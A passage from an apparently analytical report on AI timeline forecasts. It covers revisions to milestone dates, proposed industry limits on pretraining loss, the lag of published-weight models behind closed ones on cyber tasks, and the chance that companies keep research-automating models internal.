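*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), the source of the February entry, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, steps that took 12 months in the scenario take about 18, so the gap between capabilities grows as well as the delay. Before counting any help from AI, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected an even slower pace because growth in computing power and staff would slow. By July, new data had raised the estimate from about 65% to about 75%.

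The order of the milestones never changed, but their definitions make that almost inevitable, because an AI that beats top experts at virtually everything will normally beat them at AI research too.

The November revision shows how unstable the gaps are. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, using METR's assessment, that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance by November, and they could not say with confidence why their model had been wrong. METR's assessment was also the largest reason for the new dates, so the doubts about the redacted evidence and the cause of Anthropic's acceleration also apply to the revision.

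Their different methods put the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher anywhere from February 2027 to mid-2028. Since AI met the strong threshold for cyberattack by December 2026, full research automation would follow two to about 18 months later. Other models give a much longer gap. One by Thomas Kwa, published in METR's *Notes* in February 2026, predicts 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. Kwa's model is older and uses a different milestone, but a planner choosing between the two forecasts would have to prepare for a gap of either a few months or more than five years.

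### Gaps that depend on people

All of the November dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, but companies are now discussing how to do so. Pachocki proposes that they adopt common limits on loss and other measures, and pass each limit only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. A limit set between two capability thresholds would lengthen the gap between them for as long as companies respected it.

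A limit on pretraining might shorten later gaps between capabilities. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, supports shared measures but sees drawbacks in using loss alone, since it leaves out reinforcement learning. Lorica explains that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, and that they could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Once the limit was lifted, progress could be faster than before.

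Safeguards create a different kind of gap, between the first model with a capability and the first one that anyone can misuse. For cyber tasks, models with published weights have trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months. If a closed model reached a cyber threshold in January and another reached a biological threshold in April, the cyber capability would become available without safeguards between May and August, after the biological capability first appeared. For a government worried about what companies can build, the cyber capability would come first, by three months. A government worried about unrestricted use would also need to know how long the biological capability will take to reach models with published weights, which could be longer or shorter than the lag for cyber.

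Companies may also keep a capability to themselves. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected AI companies to reserve models that can do AI research for internal use, and only a fifth expected a public release. The reason they mentioned most often for keeping models internal was competitive advantage, followed by the fact that serving customers uses computing power that a company could use for its own research. Investors' demands for revenue give companies a reason to release the models. If companies keep them internal, research automation could begin to shorten the other gaps before outsiders know the models exist.

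Widespread use can take longer still. Sarma and colleagues note that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but electricity took decades to raise measured productivity. How quickly superhuman persuasion affects elections, for example, will depend on campaign budgets and platform rules as well as the models.

If AI progress speeds up but delays caused by people do not shrink, those delays will make up a growing share of each gap. Suppose two capabilities are technically 19 months apart, and the laboratory trial for the later one takes six months longer than the test for the earlier one. The results appear 25 months apart, and testing accounts for about a quarter of the gap. If AI progress became four times as fast while the trial took just as long, the results would appear about 11 months apart, and testing would account for more than half the gap. Evaluators could estimate the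 testing delay fairly well in advance, since they know how long it takes to recruit volunteers and run an experiment, and they could shorten it by starting preparations before the model exists.
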